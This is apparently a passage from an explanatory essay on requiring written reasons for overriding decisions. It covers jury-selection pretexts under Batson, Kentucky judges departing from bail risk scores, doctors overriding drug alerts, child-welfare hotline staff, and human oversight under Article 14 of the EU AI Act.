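In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Supreme Court made Marshall's prediction more likely to come true. A prosecutor said he had removed a Black man because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The Court held that the reason given at the second step doesn't have to be persuasive or even plausible. A judge can still disbelieve it at the third step, but doing so means finding that the lawyer discriminated on purpose and lied about it.

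Some prosecutors prepared their reasons in advance. "Batson Justifications", a handout from a 1990s training course for North Carolina prosecutors, listed acceptable reasons for removing a juror, such as the juror's body language or clothes. In 2012, the law professors Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien published a study of 173 death-penalty cases in the state. Prosecutors had removed 53% of eligible Black jurors and 26% of the others, and a large gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences such as jurors' doubts about the death penalty.

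California appeal courts found a violation in 18 of the 683 appeals that raised the issue between 2006 and 2018, or 2.6%, according to a 2020 report from Berkeley's law school. That alone doesn't prove that the reasons given in the other cases were pretexts, because many objections may have been weak.

In a 2007 experiment, the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor who could remove one of two jurors from the trial of a Black defendant. One juror was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. When he was presented as Black, 77% of participants removed him, compared with 53% when he was presented as white. When explaining their choice, participants seldom mentioned race and usually cited things like his articles.

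So race made the difference in at least 24 of every 77 removals of the Black journalist. But the articles were real and relevant, and some participants would have removed him whatever his race, so a judge who checked the reason in any one case would have found nothing wrong. This is a worse problem for the locating rule than an invented fault, because someone can reject an argument out of prejudice and still point to a real weakness in it, and checking the weakness won't expose the prejudice. The same problem can affect written reasons for overriding software.

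Comparing cases works better than checking reasons one at a time. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia trial from 1987. To justify removing one Black woman, a prosecutor had said she was too close in age to the teenage defendant. She was 34, and the prosecution had accepted younger white jurors. The prosecutors' own notes marked Black jurors with a "B" and highlighted their names in green. The defence obtained those notes only in 2006, and most defendants never see anything similar.

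### Washington and Arizona

Washington State changed the test in 2018 with General Rule 37. A judge there must now refuse the challenge if an objective observer who knows about unconscious bias *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor. The judge no longer has to decide whether the lawyer meant to discriminate. Judges may be more willing to refuse challenges under this rule because they can do so without calling the lawyer a liar.

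The rule also presumes that some reasons for removing a juror are invalid, such as distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood or having a relative with a criminal record, because lawyers have often used them to exclude minority jurors. If a lawyer says that a juror was inattentive or avoided eye contact, the judge or the other side must be able to confirm it. This rules out some easy pretexts, but also some honest observations that no one else can confirm.

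Arizona went further in January 2022, when it became the first American state to abolish peremptory challenges in all its state trials. To remove a juror, lawyers must now convince the judge that the juror can't be fair. The state's Supreme Court also encouraged longer questioning and written questionnaires, which may help lawyers turn a vague suspicion into a reason they can state.

How much Arizona lost depends on how good lawyers' hunches were. In a 1978 study of 12 federal criminal trials, Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond had the removed jurors stay, watch the trial and say how they would have voted. On a scale where 100 meant perfect use of challenges and 0 meant no benefit, defence lawyers averaged 17 and prosecutors about 0. Twelve trials are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs feedback to be trustworthy, since a lawyer almost never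 learns how a removed juror would have voted.

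## Written reasons for overriding a risk score or a drug alert

Unlike lawyers who remove jurors, judges who set bail get some feedback on their decisions, but it is one-sided. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public may hear about it, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Many American courts give judges a computer-generated risk score to help them decide, and judges may reject it. Hospitals have similar software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Some of these systems ask people who reject the advice to give a reason.

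### "Flight risk" in Kentucky

Kentucky's score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that courts used from 2011 to 2013. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points. A missed court date, earlier misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug abuse added 2 points each. Someone with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. A previous felony conviction would add a point and make them high risk. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

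In June 2011 a new Kentucky law made judges consider a defendant's risk level and told them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could still disagree, and the law required little explanation when they did. The main section, *Pretrial release and bail options* in the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), requires a written order only when a judge refuses a separate benefit, a credit of $100 toward bail for each day in jail. Preston's (2011) guide for defence lawyers, *Pretrial Release and HB463*, lists two other situations that require a written order, involving certain drug charges and bail during an appeal.

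Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that for most departures, judges only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone. The score already took into account whether the defendant was likely to miss court, so "flight risk" mostly tells the officer that the judge disagrees, without identifying a fault in the score. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

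### How often judges departed, and for whom

If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without requiring money, overruling the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% this way, and others released almost nobody.

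The departures also widened a racial gap. Albright's slides on the study compare what happened after the reform with what would have happened if the recommendations had been automatic:

| Share released without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the recommendation decided every case | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| What judges decided | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

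In an interview with The Intercept, Stevenson said that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black. Albright's later analysis suggests that most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often in general.

If that is right, reading a judge's reasons one case at a time would reveal very little. Comparing all of one judge's cases works better for catching the invented reasons that lawyers give in jury selection, but here it would still miss most of the gap, so someone would have to compare different courts.

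### Who takes the blame

Albright asked whether the recommendation had any effect beyond telling judges the risk level, which they could already request before the reform. The study covers about 131,000 cases and compares defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it.

After the reform, judges were 13.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the line than for those just above it. Part of that gap arose because defendants above the line also carried the label "high risk" and more often had felony convictions. Those differences existed before the reform too, when the gap was 6.1 points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 7.6 points. Judges had probably not consulted the risk level in about a fifth of earlier cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions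 30–40% more common in borderline cases.

Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. In a made-up example, a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released without money bail, and a 50% chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail. The judge gives a bad release a weight of 10 and detention a weight of 1. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 1 for release and 0.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money bail. If the recommendation takes some of the blame off the judge and so cuts the weight of a bad release from 10 to 4, the result for release falls to 0.4 and the judge waives money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

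The best evidence for this comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a risk score to see that these defendants were low risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results look more impressive than Stevenson and Doleac's partly because Albright counts first decisions to waive money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac's headline figures count people who left jail, including those who paid bail.

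Stevenson and Doleac also blame judges' incentives for the disappointing results. Kentucky's judges face elections, and voters notice a released defendant who commits a crime more than a harmless one who stays in jail. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, a similar tool for sentencing barely changed the share of eligible offenders who avoided prison or got a lighter alternative (33% instead of 34%). New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after its reform, and its judges owed their jobs to governors who supported the change. The three states differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but fear of blame probably affected judges far more than having to give a reason such as "flight risk" by phone.

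An overseer who overrules an AI system's conclusion and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone, and her written reason gives critics something to quote. If she follows the system and it turns out to be wrong, she can point to its recommendation.

### The judges whose overrides helped

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city were right to override algorithmic recommendations. The judges overrode 18% of them, including about 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and more than half of recommendations to detain one.

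A judge might override a recommendation only because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. For example, if a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest scores. The researchers couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but they could estimate it from differences between strict and lenient judges because the court's shift system assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

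On average, overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm were also generally fairer to non-white defendants.

The successful judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Angelova and colleagues think these judges made better use of information the algorithm didn't have, such as strong ties to the neighbourhood that a defence lawyer might mention at the hearing. The less successful judges seem to have added noise. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

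A judge who had just heard such news probably wouldn't write it on a form. The study didn't examine written reasons, so it doesn't show whether good judges write better ones. But its method can identify people whose vetoes deserve weight without asking them to explain any veto.

### Mandatory boxes and empty answers

Doctors override drug alerts much more often than those judges overrode bail recommendations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

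The type of alert explains much of this variation. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at one American teaching hospital overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides were appropriate across the alert types reviewed, but the share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 2% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Requiring a careful explanation for every duplicate-drug override would therefore waste a great deal of time, while someone reviewing the kidney overrides would nearly always find a problem.

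Requiring a reason also doesn't guarantee that anyone gives one. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but the researchers classified 53% of the responses as "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons for these alerts would have helped a pharmacist decide whether the prescription was safe. Other common answers were that the patient already took both drugs or that someone was monitoring the patient.

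A poor written reason doesn't prove that the override was wrong. A busy doctor may know exactly why a prescription is safe and still type something useless. The written reasons would then give a later reviewer very little help in telling good overrides from bad ones.

### Trials of asking for more

The clearest evidence that demanding reasons can change behaviour comes from a trial on antibiotics. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 practices to different combinations of interventions. In one intervention, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for an illness such as a cold saw a request to justify it. Their response went into the patient's record, which showed "no justification given" if they left it blank. In another, doctors received emails comparing their prescribing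 with their colleagues'.

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% |

After adjustment, and compared with no intervention, requiring a justification cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points and the emails cut it by 5. Since the emails asked for no reasons, part of the benefit of written justifications may have come from doctors knowing that colleagues could see what they did. A year after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, close to the 11.8% in practices with no intervention.

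A less visible demand did not lead clinicians to drop more risky orders in a trial by Strom and colleagues (2010) of an alert about combining the blood thinner warfarin with certain painkillers. Some clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, and others saw an ordinary alert they could ignore. The first group dropped the risky order 25% of the time and the second 28%. The trial comes close to comparing required with optional reasons, but the required response did not have to be a full explanation.

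The same team also tried an alert that was almost impossible to override, this time for warfarin and an antibiotic. Clinicians who saw it dropped the order 57% of the time, versus 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

The antibiotic trial couldn't have detected this kind of harm as easily, because it counted prescriptions that guidelines already classed as inappropriate. It shows that asking for a reason can prevent bad departures from advice, but not how many good departures the same request would prevent.

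### Child-abuse calls and miscalculated scores

Requiring overseers to name the faulty step would be hardest on people who can tell that an output is wrong but don't know what caused the error. Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were in roughly this position. They used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs.

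De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. So people can reject a bad output without first finding the bug, and a moderate obstacle doesn't always stop them.

The overrides had some factual basis. The errors affected information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that staff could look up the correct history in other records. A worker could therefore have written "this family has had several earlier cases" without knowing that the software had missed them. That reason would satisfy a rule requiring a relevant fact, but not one requiring the worker to identify the faulty part of the calculation.

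Overrides also had a better effect on racial disparities here than in Kentucky. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that staff sent Black and white children's cases for investigation at rates 9 percentage points apart. The gap would have been 20 points if the algorithm had decided alone. In interviews, staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and corrected for things the score handled badly.

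Doctors can evidently be misled by bad advice even when they have the facts of a case and are free to reject the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT that they could ignore. All the doctors had been trained in using AI. Those who saw correct advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

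### Workload, defaults and one-click acceptance

Workload can lead clinicians to override advice for reasons unrelated to its merits. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a software reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. A mandatory reason box adds to that workload, which may deter some careless overrides but make others more careless.

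Default settings can change people's decisions without requiring them to give a reason. When an American health system changed its prescribing software so that doctors could still prescribe any brand-name drug but had to tick a box to do so, the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to 98%, according to Patel and colleagues (2016). If the system had also added a box for written reasons at the same time, people might easily have attributed the rise to that box.

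Fear of superiors can also discourage overrides. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three groups by computer, and the group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, attributed this partly to lack of time and partly to fear of repercussions from supervisors. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court officers needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation, and they generally followed it. Judges, who needed no approval, overrode 18% of recommendations. Officers and judges have different jobs, so the approval requirement may not explain the whole difference.

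The Guardian reported in 2024 on a tool that suggests which migrants the British Home Office should take action against. An official who rejects a suggestion has to write an explanation, while one who accepts it only has to click a button. This gives officials with no strong view a reason to accept. The department could remove this bias by asking for a short reason either way, or by asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections.

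### What Article 14 asks for

By contrast, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, policing and the courts. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

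Article 14 doesn't require overseers to give a reason for rejecting a system's output, but it doesn't forbid employers to ask for one. If an employer made rejection slow or risky enough, though, overseers could hardly use their power to reject. Other laws may require reasons, as when a judge has to explain a ruling.

The burdens the Act does add tend to fall on people who accept a system's output. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system's output. The Home Office tool, by contrast, requires officials to explain themselves when they disagree with its output.

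Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, overseers in late 2026 can't yet rely on Article 14.

Where it applies, the right to override may have less effect than its drafters hoped. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice they were free to reject. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.
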